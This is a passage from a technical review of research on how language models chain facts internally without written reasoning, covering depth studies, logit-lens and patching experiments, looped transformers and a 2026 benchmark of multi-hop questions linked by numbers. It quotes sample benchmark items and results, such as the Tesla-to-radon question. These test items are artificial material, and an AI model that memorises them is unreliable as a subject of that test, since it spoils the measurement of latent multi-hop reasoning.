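Csordás and colleagues also asked whether the architecture or the training causes this fixed use of depth. Small transformers trained from scratch on arithmetic used higher layers for later steps, but fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on the same kind of problem changed its use of layers little. They suggest that pretraining may be a cause because it trains a model to predict every token, including questions that nobody could predict. Small models trained to predict only the answers used more of their layers on the answers.

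### The same computation spread over more layers

Deeper models do perform better on average. Csordás and colleagues found that depth predicted performance across 132 open models on a public leaderboard, even after they accounted for the width of the vectors and MLPs. To see what the added layers do, they compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, with Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. For each of the 1,344 pairs of layers, one from each model, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the larger model's vector from the smaller model's.

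A layer in the larger model tended to best match the layer at the same relative depth in the smaller model. For example, the vectors halfway up the 14B model were most similar to those halfway up the 1.5B model. If the larger model used its added layers for new kinds of computation, the smaller model's vectors should predict the vectors in those layers poorly. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the larger model takes the same steps in smaller increments.

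This would undermine the main prediction of the layer-count version. If one hop takes a third of the layers in both a 28-layer model and a 48-layer model, both models fit the same number of hops. It would also explain why the bridge entity appeared at similar relative depths in Llama 3 8B and 70B in the 2024 measurements. However, the evidence comes from a single pair of models. The prediction error also covers the whole vector, most of which is unrelated to any bridge entity, so a new lookup could change a small part of the vector without disturbing the pattern.

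Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the comparison to four sizes of Qwen 2.5. They define effective depth as the layer at which a model stops building new features and starts refining its output, and they locate it in three ways:

- where layers switch from mostly erasing parts of the residual stream to mostly reinforcing it
- where the difference between the logit lens output and the final output falls below half its maximum
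- where more than 30% of the logit lens's top five words match those of the final output

The table gives effective depth as a share of all layers for the chat versions of the models, by the first two measures. HellaSwag tests everyday language understanding, and AIME is a maths contest for strong high-school students.

| Model | Layers | Erasing to reinforcing, HellaSwag | Erasing to reinforcing, AIME | Logit lens difference, HellaSwag | Logit lens difference, AIME |
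|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28 | 61% | 71% | 79% | 86% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28 | 64% | 68% | 93% | 93% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 48 | 58% | 65% | 85% | 90% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 64 | 69% | 69% | 95% | 92% |

By the first measure, the share hardly depends on model size, and contest maths raises it by at most ten percentage points. Hu and colleagues conclude that models don't use more of their depth for harder problems. Versions of the same models that had been trained to write long reasoning did not use more depth either, which suggests that their better results come from the written text.

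The two measures give different estimates of how much depth is in use. One puts the change at about two thirds of the stack and the other at about nine tenths, which leaves very different numbers of layers for a late hop. Estimates from a single measure can also vary widely by dataset: for one 1.5B model, the logit lens measure placed the change at layer 20 on HellaSwag, layer 24 on AIME and layer 1 on GSM8K. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

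A stable share of the layers is a larger number of layers in a deeper model. By the first measure, on HellaSwag, effective depth rises from layer 16 in the 1.5B model to layer 43 in the 32B model. If each hop took a fixed number of layers, the larger model would have room for more hops. The result counts against the layer-count version only if a hop takes more layers in a deeper model, as the linear maps suggest. A contest problem is also harder than an everyday sentence mostly because its solution has many steps. A model can write those steps out, so predicting any one token may not need a longer chain.

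### Family stories with two to ten hops

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, suspected that loose definitions of difficulty and averaging over many answer tokens had hidden an effect, so they used short stories with an exact number of hops.

In one two-hop story, John is Michael's son and Elizabeth is John's sister, and the last sentence breaks off before the word for Elizabeth's relation to Michael. The model should continue with "daughter". The answer is always one of 14 family words, each a single token, so the model must compute it in one forward pass. The test used 100 generated stories for each length from two to ten hops, on models from GPT-2 with 117 million parameters to Phi-4 with 14 billion.

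They applied the logit lens to the last token and recorded the layer at which family words, and then the correct word, became likely. In most small models, the probability started to rise at the same layer regardless of the story's length, and accuracy was poor. In Qwen2 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, it started to rise several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones, as one would expect if extra hops take extra layers.

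They also used activation patching to trace one family relation through the model. They changed a relation in the story, for example from "brother" to "father", and then restored the original vector at one token and one layer. If this restored the original answer, the relation's information was at that token and layer. In longer stories, the information left its own token at lower layers. It also reached the last token at lower layers on average, but this result disappeared in stories with a wider variety of relations. Longer chains therefore seemed to make models start combining information earlier, which is a way to use more layers without finishing later.

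The effect was clearer after fine-tuning. Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, either by changing all the weights or by LoRA, which adds a small trainable correction, here only to the attention weights. Patching showed that both kinds of model began combining relations earlier and finished later as chains grew. With full fine-tuning, logit lens accuracy also rose at higher layers on longer chains, and the last relation in the story reached the final token first, while the first relation reached it last. These fully fine-tuned models did badly on stories of 11 to 15 hops. Curth and colleagues suggest that a model that already uses all its layers on the lengths it was trained on has no spare layers for longer ones. The LoRA models kept their accuracy on the longer stories, but their logit lens results showed no adaptation to length.

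Differences in design can explain why the earlier studies found nothing. Hu and colleagues compared whole benchmarks and averaged over every token in long answers, including many tokens that are easy to predict whatever the problem. Csordás and colleagues varied the number of hops, but their depth score left out the token that the last hop produces, which is the only token Curth and colleagues looked at.

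Their result is weaker evidence about recall, because the story supplies every fact. Attention can fetch a relation from the prompt at any layer, so the result does not test the storage version of the hypothesis. With only 14 possible relations, a model can also combine neighbouring links before it reaches the end, as in the theorists' construction that needs about log k layers for k hops. Most of the patching results come from stories about brothers and sisters, in which adding a sibling usually leaves the answer unchanged. Patching covered at most 30 stories for each model and length.

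The final layers also interfere with the measurement. Phi-4-Reasoning had up to 50% of ten-hop answers right at intermediate layers but only 10% at the final layer, where it often predicted a blank to fill in instead. It was trained on a chat format that the stories don't use, which probably explains part of the drop.

### Final answers before the first bridge entity

Liu and colleagues tested recall on MQuAKE, using GPT-J (28 layers) and Llama 3 8B (32 layers). They kept only the questions where a model answered the full question correctly and also recalled every single fact in the chain. They then used Patchscopes, with the same settings as Biran and colleagues, to find the lowest layer at which each entity could be read.

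A four-hop version of the running example is "What is the capital of the birth country of the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" The bridge entities are Lennon, Ono and Japan, and the answer is Tokyo. If the model followed the chain in order, Lennon would have to appear at "Imagine" before Tokyo appeared at the last token.

The table gives the average layers for Llama 3 8B. For the filtered columns, Liu and colleagues kept only the 10% of Patchscopes texts most similar to the question. The last column shows the number of questions where the answer appeared at a strictly lower layer than the first bridge entity, out of those where Patchscopes found both.

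| Hops | First bridge entity at the subject | Answer at the last token | First bridge entity, filtered | Answer, filtered | Questions with the answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 5.4 | 11.5 | 37% of 258 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 7.4 | 46% of 185 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 5.9 | 5.1 | 70% of 116 |

Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. In the average layers for the answer and the first bridge entity, it appears only at four hops, but the last column shows it in more than a third of two-hop questions too. GPT-J does not show it in this strict form. On four-hop questions, its first bridge entity appeared at layer 5.4 on average and its answer at layer 9.5.

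Their explanation extends the two phases that Geva and colleagues found for single facts, recall by MLPs and extraction by attention, to recall at several token positions at once. At the last token, the words of the question alone may bring up Tokyo as a candidate before the model has settled on Lennon. Attention in higher layers then selects the answer. The probability of an answer becomes a sum over possible routes:

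P(answer | question) = Σ P(route | question) · P(answer | route, question)

One route goes hop by hop, and another goes directly from the question to the answer. On this account, the orderly sequence that other researchers found is only the most likely route. A model fails when its lower layers recall too little about the later entities, or when attention fails to raise the answer above the bridge entities. Patchscopes did find the later entities less often in questions that the models got wrong.

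To test whether early recall influences the output, they added noise to the subject of the question, saved the resulting vectors, and pasted them one at a time into a normal run. In GPT-J, vectors at the last few tokens in lower layers had more effect on the answer than vectors at the subject, and the difference grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3 8B, the last tokens mattered much less than the subject. This fits the account poorly, because Llama 3 is the model in which the answer appears first. Whatever Patchscopes reads at Llama 3's last token near layer 4 seems to have little influence on the model's output.

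### Computation, association or noise

Llama 3 8B is very unlikely to have actually computed four hops by layer 4. Even the small models that Yao and colleagues trained on far fewer and simpler facts needed five layers for four hops. Llama 3 8B would also have to recognise the subject's name first, which takes several layers.

Noise can produce early readings. Liu and colleagues point out that Patchscopes often produces common entities such as countries and cities when it reads a low layer, and that these can match by accident. The descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung in the second prompt probably make such words more likely. Recording the lowest layer makes the problem worse, because one accidental match among all the texts generated for low layers can lower the result. A final answer that is a common country would then appear early more often than the name of an obscure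 singer.

The filters reduce the inversion at four hops. The answer appears before the first bridge entity by 1.4 layers without a filter, by 0.8 with the filter in the table, and by only 0.2 when the filter ranks the texts across all questions together. But similarity to the question tests accuracy only indirectly. A better control would count how often Patchscopes finds a wrong entity of the same kind, such as the answer to another question.

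Other work gives more reason to doubt readings from such low layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Like the logit lens, it turns a hidden vector into words, but it first corrects for how later layers change vectors on average, which makes lower layers easier to read. Its output was still noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of a model. In Llama 3 8B, that third ends at about layer 10, and the inversion lies entirely below that layer. The paper used a different method on different models, so its result may not apply to the inversion.

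Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested how much methods like Patchscopes reveal about a hidden vector itself. They asked Llama 3.1 8B for simple facts, such as a country's currency. The model was right 38% of the time when it used Patchscopes to answer from a copied vector, and 64% of the time when it had only the original text and the question. They also trained another model to reconstruct the original text from the hidden vector. An ordinary model given this reconstruction did about as well as Patchscopes on three of the six kinds of fact.

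These results support Ghandeharioun and colleagues' warning that the model can add knowledge the vector lacks. In the four-hop case, the model writes several tokens when it describes a vector, so it could name Lennon or Ono in that text and reach Tokyo from there, even if the original run had not identified any of them by layer 4.

The remaining possibility is a learned association, and accuracy on MQuAKE is evidence for it. The table includes only questions for which the model knew every fact. The expected column shows p^(k−1), the predicted accuracy at k hops if handovers are independent, where p is the model's two-hop accuracy.

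| Hops | Llama 3 8B, right to wrong | Accuracy | Expected | GPT-J, right to wrong | Accuracy | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 609 to 420 | 59% | – | 233 to 298 | 44% | – |
| 3 | 330 to 477 | 41% | 35% | 133 to 366 | 27% | 19% |
| 4 | 275 to 397 | 41% | 21% | 42 to 178 | 19% | 8% |

Llama 3 8B is as accurate at four hops as at three, and twice as accurate as it would be if handovers were independent. If the model were running out of layers, accuracy should fall faster on longer chains than expected from independent handovers, but it falls more slowly. Both models are more accurate than expected at every chain length.

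The likely reason is that MQuAKE does not screen out shortcuts. It does not exclude questions whose first and last entities appear together in some text, and a long chain may end in an answer that is easy to guess. When Yang and colleagues removed such questions from their two-hop set, scores fell to about a third. Liu and colleagues' counts also omit questions that a model answered correctly without knowing one of the single facts, though these would have allowed a direct estimate of how often shortcuts succeed. The MQuAKE figures are therefore poor evidence that Llama 3 8B can chain four facts, or of how many it can chain at most.

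*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* shows that a model can answer some kinds of questions directly and others step by step. In Llama 3 3B, the logit lens clearly showed the intermediate word when the task was to give the Spanish for a word's opposite. When the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, it showed no trace of the director, even in correct answers. Across all the tasks, 82% of examples showed either a strong trace of an intermediate result or almost none. Direct answers were more common where a single fixed shift could move the input word's vector close to the answer's.

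The same study also found that as Llama 3 grew from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the share of questions that a model got wrong despite knowing both hops fell from 72% to 39%. The deeper 405B model did no better than the 70B model.

### Changing the bridge entity inside the model

*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) tested Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 34 layers, on questions such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas". For 25 American cities where the model answered correctly, the J-lens ranked the correct state among its top five words at the city's token from about layer 7. No wrong state reached the top five there, a control that the MQuAKE readings lack. This result is still a reading, which is weaker evidence than changing a vector.

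In the American questions, the state appeared at the last token at about layer 23 and the capital at about layer 27, and the state came first in 92% of cases. For 30 cities outside the United States, the capital appeared at the same layer as the country or earlier in 77% of cases, as expected if the model had memorized a link between a city and its country's capital. Both patterns therefore occur in a single model, on questions with the same structure.

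Zahedi and colleagues then replaced "Texas" with "California" in the vector at "Dallas". At layer 21, this kind of swap produced the new state's capital in 92% of 40 American pairs. The same swap at the last token, where the state was also readable, produced the new capital in at most 8% of pairs. On the Dallas question, the last-token swap made the model answer "California". They conclude that the model works out the capital from the state at the city's token, and that the copy of the state at the last token plays no part.

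The timing fits the suggestion by Biran and colleagues that attention moves information to the last token at a fixed depth. The U.S. state is readable at "Dallas" from layer 7, but changing the city's vector affects the answer until layer 25, when about a quarter of the layers remain. Finishing the first hop early therefore does not make the transfer happen earlier. If a third hop had to wait for this transfer, it would have at most nine layers left, and the model also needs some of those to turn the answer into output.

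Most of Gemma's wrong answers named the bridge entity instead of the final answer. For example, when asked for the capital of the state containing Tampa, it answered "Florida". Too few layers after the transfer would produce this error, but so would upper layers that can only convert a bridge entity into output, the mismatch Zhang and colleagues describe.

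## 2025 and 2026: adding depth by running the same layers again

A looped transformer could in principle continue where Gemma 3 4B stopped at "Florida", because it runs the question through the same layers again, starting from the vectors the previous run produced.

### How a looped transformer works

At the top of the stack, a looped transformer returns all its vectors to the bottom and repeats the trip a set number of times before it predicts a word. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoLoop*, write each trip, or loop, as

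H(k+1) = f(H(k))

where H(0) holds the vectors of the input tokens, f is the whole stack of layers, and H(k) holds the vectors after k loops. A model with 4 layers and 6 loops runs each question through 24 layers in one forward pass, but has the weights of only 4.

With the Imagine question, the first loop can identify the performer as John Lennon. In the second loop, the lowest layers receive vectors that already represent him. These same layers store facts about people, so they can now retrieve Yoko Ono. Back-patching does something similar, but only to one vector and after a search for a suitable pair of layers. Looping applies to every vector, and the model usually trains that way from the start.

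Each loop adds the depth that is missing under the layer-count version and makes every stored fact available again, as the storage version requires, so looping directly tests both. Success does not rule out a representation mismatch, because training can bring the two forms of an entity together, as in the looped model of Zhang and colleagues. It would be good evidence of a mismatch if looping failed in a model that had already found the bridge entity.

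Stacking new layers also adds depth, but training has to store facts in each one. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether looping lets a model store more facts. They trained models with 1 to 40 million parameters on biographies of up to 500,000 invented people. Looped and ordinary models both stored about 2 bits per parameter, so any advantage of looped models on multi-hop questions must come from how they use their facts.

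### Loops compared with new layers

Zhu and colleagues also trained models on three-hop questions of the kind that Yao and colleagues had designed. They ran a 6-layer stack once, twice or four times, and compared it with an ordinary 24-layer model. Each model trained on between 20,000 and 200,000 different questions, out of 800,000 possible ones. Models with more loops needed fewer questions to learn the task, and the looped models also needed fewer than the 24-layer model.

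Neither version of the late-resolution hypothesis predicts this gain. Yao and colleagues had found that four layers are enough for three hops in this task, so the 6-layer model did not lack depth. Each fact also always appears at the same hop, so an ordinary model needs only one copy of it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an ordinary model has to learn the lookup procedure separately at each depth, while a looped model learns it once. If so, a model's architecture affects how much training on compositions it needs, and looping can help even when the problem is a lack of such training.

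They found a similar advantage in arithmetic when models evaluated expressions such as (a × b) + c modulo 23 without written steps. The table shows accuracy on the longest expressions in each training range.

| Layers × loops | Up to 10 operations | Up to 16 | Up to 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 1 | 21.5% | 8.4% | 7.5% |
| 3 × 1 | 75.4% | 29.8% | 11.0% |
| 6 × 1 | 84.7% | 59.5% | 20.0% |
| 12 × 1 | 93.6% | 94.4% | 34.8% |
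| 2 × 6 | 98.1% | 96.3% | 78.0% |
| 3 × 4 | 97.9% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
| 6 × 2 | 93.4% | 88.5% | 35.1% |

Ordinary models improved with every increase in layers, so depth matters for this task. But three layers run four times did far better on the longest expressions than twelve separate layers, with a quarter of the layer weights. The training budget was fixed, and the 12-layer model might have caught up with more training.

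### Chains longer than those in training

In *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (April 2026), Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues tested how many hops a looped model can follow. They used 200 invented entities and 10 relations, and any fact could appear at any hop. A 4-layer model learned two-hop questions first and moved to the next length each time it reached 95% accuracy on the current one.

The 4-layer model learned longer chains when it trained with more loops. It managed two or three hops when its layers ran only once, 13 with 6 loops (24 layers in total), and 16 with 8 loops (32 layers). When the number of loops varied at random between 2 and 8 during training, it reached 22 hops.

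Kohli and colleagues also trained ordinary models with 8, 16 and 24 layers on the same questions, one of the few times a study has varied the number of ordinary layers on a multi-hop task. The deeper models generally learned longer chains than the 4-layer model, as the layer-count version predicts, but they did worse than looped models with the same total depth. The storage version can explain this difference, because an ordinary model needs a separate copy of a fact for every depth at which a chain might use it.

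The looped models also answered longer chains than any in their training data, but only when they ran more loops than in training. With extra loops, the 6-loop model reached 17 hops and the 8-loop model reached 24. The weights were the same, so the shorter runs must have failed for lack of depth. Models trained with four loops or fewer did not reach longer chains with extra loops, and none of the ordinary models handled chains longer than those they had trained on.

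These results support the layer-count version as a general principle, but they do not put the limit near three hops. The 6-loop and 8-loop models used about two layers per hop. At that rate, the 32 layers of Llama 3 8B would be enough for 16 hops, although a model that stores far more than the 2,000 facts in this experiment may need more layers per hop.

The model's preference for the correct answer rose with each loop up to a peak and then declined, and the peak was lower for longer chains. The gains also depended on a particular choice of starting weights. When Kohli and colleagues trained the same 5-loop model from the more common starting weights with five random seeds, some runs gained from extra loops, others did not, and several got worse as loops increased.

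In an earlier version of Kohli and colleagues' data, models trained on up to 40 hops seemed to answer 80-hop questions. Activation patching on a 60-hop question showed that the answer depended mainly on the last few relations, because a short sequence of relations often led to the same entity wherever it started. Kohli and colleagues then removed this shortcut by rebuilding the data so that no relation leads from two different entities to the same one.

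### Following the bridge entities through the loops

Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, examined two of the models that Kohli and colleagues had released. Trained classifiers could identify the bridge entities from the hidden vectors, and entities later in the chain became identifiable in later loops.

They then tested whether the model uses these entities. In ten-hop questions, they replaced the part of one token's vector that encodes the current bridge entity with the matching part from another question. The other question had a different starting entity but the same remaining relations. The model then gave the answer that follows from the new entity in 79% to 99% of cases. When the replacement encoded the same entity, reached through different relations, the model kept its original answer in more than 99%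 of cases. The model could therefore use an entity regardless of which relations had led to it, which a representation mismatch would prevent.

After one loop, the change had usually reached the next two entities, sometimes the third and almost never the fourth. Each loop has four layers, so this is consistent with each hop taking roughly two layers.

In theory, a looped model can follow a path much faster. Zhu and colleagues proved that a one-layer looped transformer can determine whether a path of length D connects two entities in about log₂ D loops, even when some of the links are stored in its weights. The proof uses vectors with two numbers for every entity and lets tokens attend to later ones. A model that knows a million entities would need vectors of two million numbers, so the result does not establish what a language model can do.

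### When a single fact becomes available

Massoli and colleagues also compared the depth at which looped and ordinary models recall a single fact. They trained looped models, which run an 11-layer stack 4 or 8 times, and ordinary models with 44 or 88 layers on the same biographies of 20,000 to 100,000 invented people. At each depth, they measured how well a trained probe could predict a person's university, employer and other attributes from the hidden vector.

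Ordinary models with vectors the same size as the looped models' reached half of their final score at 81% to 88% of their depth. The looped models reached half of theirs at 23% to 65%, and later in that range when they had to store facts about more people. An ordinary model trained on separate facts can therefore recall a fact only near its top layers, where few layers remain for a second hop, as the late-resolution hypothesis describes.

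The delay is not necessary, though. When Massoli and colleagues trained looped models to give the right answer after every loop, with a separate readout for each, almost all the information was readable after the first loop in all eight configurations they tried, and final scores barely changed. If the same holds for ordinary models, training that rewards early answers might make the first hop happen earlier without adding layers. However, the looped models had vectors of only 192 to 384 numbers, and the next layers cannot always use a fact that is readable.

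### Facts that training never combined

Kohli and colleagues repeated Wang and colleagues' test on isolated facts, keeping 5% of 40,000 facts out of all two-hop training questions. A 4-layer model that ran its layers once failed completely on questions about the isolated facts, and so did an ordinary 8-layer model. The same 4-layer model succeeded after about 7,000 rounds of training when it ran its layers twice, and after about 2,000 when it ran them four times.

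Kohli and colleagues' tests of the 8-layer model add some evidence for the layer-count explanation. The bridge entity appeared around layer 5 when the facts had been part of two-hop training questions, but only at layer 7 or above when they had not, which left at most one layer for the second hop. Wang and colleagues had found it at layer 5 in both cases, which suggested that the upper layers lacked the facts. In Kohli and colleagues' model, the late appearance of the bridge entity and missing facts in the upper layers could both have contributed. Running the layers twice removes both problems, so it cannot show which mattered more.

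Fu and colleagues designed a harder test using two separate sets of 500 invented entities, with 5,000 facts in each set and the same 50 relations in both. The model learned all 10,000 facts, but its 10,000 two-hop training questions came only from set A. Every question about set B therefore required the model to combine facts about entities that had never appeared in its two-hop training.

A looped model with two loops correctly answered 71.1% of new questions about set A but only 8.3% about set B. After one loop, it recalled every individual fact correctly, and in the two-hop questions the logit lens gave the right bridge entity a probability of almost 1 in both sets. The model still had a whole loop for the second hop, with all the facts available. Neither version of the late-resolution hypothesis predicts a failure under these conditions.

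The fault was in the vector that held the bridge entity. It gave the right word when the model converted it into output, but it did not closely resemble the vector that the same word has as input. The similarity was only 0.33 for set A and 0.27 for set B, out of a possible 1. Fu and colleagues repaired it between the two loops without any training. They took the most likely word b at the bridge position and mixed its input vector e(b), rescaled, into the hidden vector h:

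h ← (1 − α)·h + α·e(b)

With α at 0.1, accuracy on set B rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. At about 0.5, it approached 100% on both sets. The second loop could evidently do the second hop once it received the intermediate entity, such as Lennon, in the form it had learned to use. This is strong evidence for the representation mismatch in this model, because the repair added no facts or layers.

### Why other looped models did better

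The looped models of Zhang and colleagues and of Kohli and colleagues did much better on isolated facts, and differences in the training data may explain this. In both studies the isolated facts were a small share of a single collection, so their entities also appeared in two-hop training questions through other facts. The models could learn from those questions to represent an entity as a bridge. The entities in Set B appeared in no two-hop training questions, much as some people in Karmim and colleagues' biographies never appeared in a composed statement.

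Fu and colleagues also trained their model far less than Kohli and colleagues did. They used 60 million examples (3,000 rounds of 20,000), while Kohli and colleagues' two-loop model needed about 2.2 billion. Fu and colleagues' data had two two-hop questions for each fact in set A, compared with about seven per chained fact in Kohli and colleagues' data. Zhang and colleagues found that different vectors for the same entity become more alike as an ordinary model trains longer, so the plain looped model might also have improved with more training. The experiment shows that looping does not automatically remove the mismatch, but it does not show how far more training would reduce it.

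### Feeding the entity back as a word

DiscoLoop builds the repair into the model. After each loop except the last, it calculates how likely every word in the vocabulary is at each position, averages the words' input vectors, weighted by these probabilities, and adds the result to the hidden vector. If the model is certain of Lennon, the next loop receives the hidden vector plus something close to the input vector for his name. DiscoLoop averages the vectors instead of choosing a single word because training needs a calculation that changes smoothly.

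| Model | New questions, set A | Questions, set B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, twice as many layers | below 20% | about 0% |
| Looped, two loops | 71.1% | 8.3% |
| DiscoLoop, two loops | close to 100% | close to 100% |

The ordinary model had the same total depth as the looped models and more weights, so new layers did not help here. On facts and questions in simple English, DiscoLoop reached almost 100% on set A and about 95% on set B. The plain looped model reached about 90% on set A but failed on set B.

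Fu and colleagues also trained models with three loops on three-hop questions. DiscoLoop correctly answered nearly all new questions about set A and about 65% of those about set B. The plain looped model and the ordinary model stayed near zero on set B. A mismatch at each handover would produce such a drop, since a three-hop chain has two handovers. The plain looped model also did worse on two-hop questions in this experiment, scoring about 40% on set A, so part of its failure at three hops may come from having only 5,000 training questions of each length.

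The repair resembles written reasoning, in which the next forward pass also receives the intermediate answer as a word, but DiscoLoop does this within a single forward pass. Each entity in the main experiment was a single token, which makes it easy to feed back. A name such as John Lennon usually takes several tokens, and the vector for "John" alone does not identify him.

### When the prompt supplies the facts

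Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, ran a single layer repeatedly, for up to 16 loops in training and more than 20 after training. The prompts gave all the relations, so the model did not need to recall stored facts and the tasks tested only whether depth was enough. One task asks whether a path links two points in a graph, another asks for the value of a nested true-or-false expression, and the third describes chains of relations in text.

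Accuracy rose once the number of loops reached the length of the problem, and on the graph task it rose abruptly from chance to nearly perfect. That jump is partly a result of the design. Chen let each position read only its direct neighbours, so information could move only one link per loop, and a path of eight links needed eight loops. Ordinary models with a fixed number of layers could barely handle graph problems longer than those in training.

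On the other two tasks, the looped model came within two percentage points of ordinary models while using a quarter of their parameters or fewer. If a model lacks only depth, new layers and repeated ones should help about equally, and here they did. Even with enough loops, accuracy on the relations in text levelled off lower than on the other two tasks, where it was near perfect.

Chen also found that training models to answer after every loop made all but the smallest worse at longer graph problems. So this method, which made single facts available early in Massoli and colleagues' work, may make models worse at problems longer than those they trained on.

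### Looped models of useful size

The experiments on stored facts all used small models, and all except Zhang and colleagues' test on Wikidata facts used invented entities. Fu and colleagues pretrained a DiscoLoop model with 440 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of ordinary text. It averaged 50.5 on seven general benchmarks, compared with 49.3 for a plain looped model. These benchmarks do not measure multi-hop recall, so the gain does not show that the model chains facts better.

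The Ouro models of Zhu and colleagues are much larger, with 1.4 or 2.6 billion parameters and up to 7.7 trillion training tokens. The smaller runs its 24 layers four times, for 96 in total, and the larger runs its 48 layers four times, for 192. They were trained on the output of every loop, so they can answer after any of them. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the smaller model scored 41% after one loop, 60% after two and 67% after four. Running it for more loops than in training lowered the score, to 64% after eight. The gains that Kohli and colleagues found from extra loops do not carry over to this test, though most of its questions do not need long chains.

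Mu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, tested how well Ouro models combine facts. Each prompt listed four people, four boxes and four colours, and asked a question such as "What colour is in Bob's box?" After one loop, the 1.4B model answered 58% of these two-hop questions correctly and the 2.6B model 65%. After three loops, the figures were 94% and 99.5%. Both models answered at least 95% of one-hop questions correctly after the first loop, so the later loops helped mainly with combining facts.

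To find out what the later loops add, Mu and Wang copied the last token's queries from the third loop into the first. A query is the vector an attention head uses at one position to search the other positions. The copied queries corrected 90% and 97% of the questions that the models got wrong after one loop but right after three. Queries from a different question corrected about as many as expected by chance. When the copied queries came from a question in which Bob had a different box, the models' most common answer was the colour in that box, in 45% and 48% of cases. So by the third loop the last token's queries specify what to search for, as expected if the first hop is complete by then.

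The effect was weaker on real questions with the relevant passages in the prompt. Copied queries made almost no difference in the smaller model. In the larger one, they corrected 34% of such failures, compared with 19% for queries from other questions, but did not redirect the model to a different bridge entity. Mu and Wang's evidence that the queries carry the bridge entity therefore comes only from the artificial prompts.

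*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) tested Ouro on 200 school maths problems from GSM8K. Without written reasoning, Ouro solved 6.5% after one loop, 20% after two, 22.5% after three and 23% after four. Part of the first jump may only reflect poor output after one loop. Going from two loops to four doubled the depth but added three percentage points, a gain within the margin of error. With written reasoning, Ouro solved about 79%, so extra depth in this form is so far a weak substitute for writing the steps out.

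None of these tests measures whether a looped model of useful size can chain natural facts from memory. Ouro would suit such a test because the same model can answer after one, two, three or four loops. Researchers could give it two-, three- and four-hop questions without shortcuts and keep only those for which it knows every fact. Under both the layer-count and storage versions, the longest answerable chain should then grow with the number of loops. If accuracy stayed low while the bridge entities were readable after the first loop, the mismatch that Fu and colleagues found in small models would be the more likely cause.

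## 2026: accuracy by number of hops in current models

Small looped models can follow a dozen or more invented facts in a row. Two studies from 2026 measured how many natural facts, learned from ordinary text, large models can chain without written reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, published results for commercial models in January. Detkov and colleagues published ImplicitHop, which covers open models, in October.

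### Questions joined by numbers

Greenblatt needed natural facts that no text would combine. Balesni and colleagues had argued that shortcuts spoiled earlier tests on natural facts. In their own experiments on invented facts, models scored no better than chance, but that result may not tell us much about facts learned in pretraining. Greenblatt therefore linked natural facts by numbers. One of his two-hop questions asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The answer is radon, element 86, because Tesla died at 86, and nobody has a reason to write about the two together.

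A three-hop question asks for the state flower of the Nth US state to join the union, where N is Alexander Pushkin's age at death. The chain runs from Pushkin to 37, from 37 to Nebraska, and from Nebraska to the goldenrod. A four-hop question runs from manganese to its atomic number (25), then to the 25th state (Arkansas), then to its number of counties (75), and finally to the Miss America of 1975.

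Greenblatt also took precautions against lucky answers. Each type of question has many possible answers, so a model that always picks the most common one scores below 5%, and the same holds for the intermediate values. He avoided phrases such as "17th US president", which a model may treat as another name for Andrew Johnson rather than as a fact to recall. No type of hop occurs twice in a question, which rules out asking for the element whose atomic number is the atomic number of oxygen.

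To check the questions, he gave them to Claude Opus 4.5 with written reasoning allowed. It answered 96.8% of them correctly and got 99.7% of the single hops right. Missing facts and badly worded questions can therefore explain few of the failures, at least for that model.

### Two, three and four hops

Greenblatt got his best results by adding filler tokens, here the numbers from 1 to 300, between the question and the answer. These tokens contain no information about the question, but they give the model more token positions to work with before it answers.

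The table compares his results with the formula p^(k−1) from the start of this report, which assumes that each hop after the first succeeds independently with the same probability p. The value of p is the two-hop score.

| Model | Two hops, measured | Three hops, predicted | Three hops, measured | Four hops, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 36% | 34% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46% | 21% | 18% | 10% |
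| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 10% | 7% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4, no filler | 17% | 3% | 5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4, best prompt | 9.7% | 1% | 3.9% | 0.1% |

At four hops, every model scored at chance or close to it.

The Gemini scores may be inflated, because Google doesn't let users switch off the model's reasoning. To get answers without it, Greenblatt showed Gemini 20 solved examples, wrote the beginning of its reply, and counted any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. Gemini might still have reasoned on some questions without OpenRouter, the service he used to reach it, returning the reasoning. He put the chance that something like this seriously inflated the scores at a little under 10%. He had also limited responses to 20 tokens, and the scores changed little with a much higher limit. The collapse at four hops is further evidence that the scores are genuine, since a model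 using hidden reasoning should have managed four hops as well.

The formula predicts Gemini's fall in accuracy from two hops to three almost exactly, with and without filler. The third hop doesn't seem to be any harder than the second, so these figures are not evidence that the model runs out of layers there. The fall at four hops is different. The formula predicts 10% for Gemini without filler and 22% with it, both well above the guessing rate. The four-hop scores of Opus 4 and GPT-4 can't test the formula, because its predictions for them are below the guessing rate.

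### What the formula takes for granted
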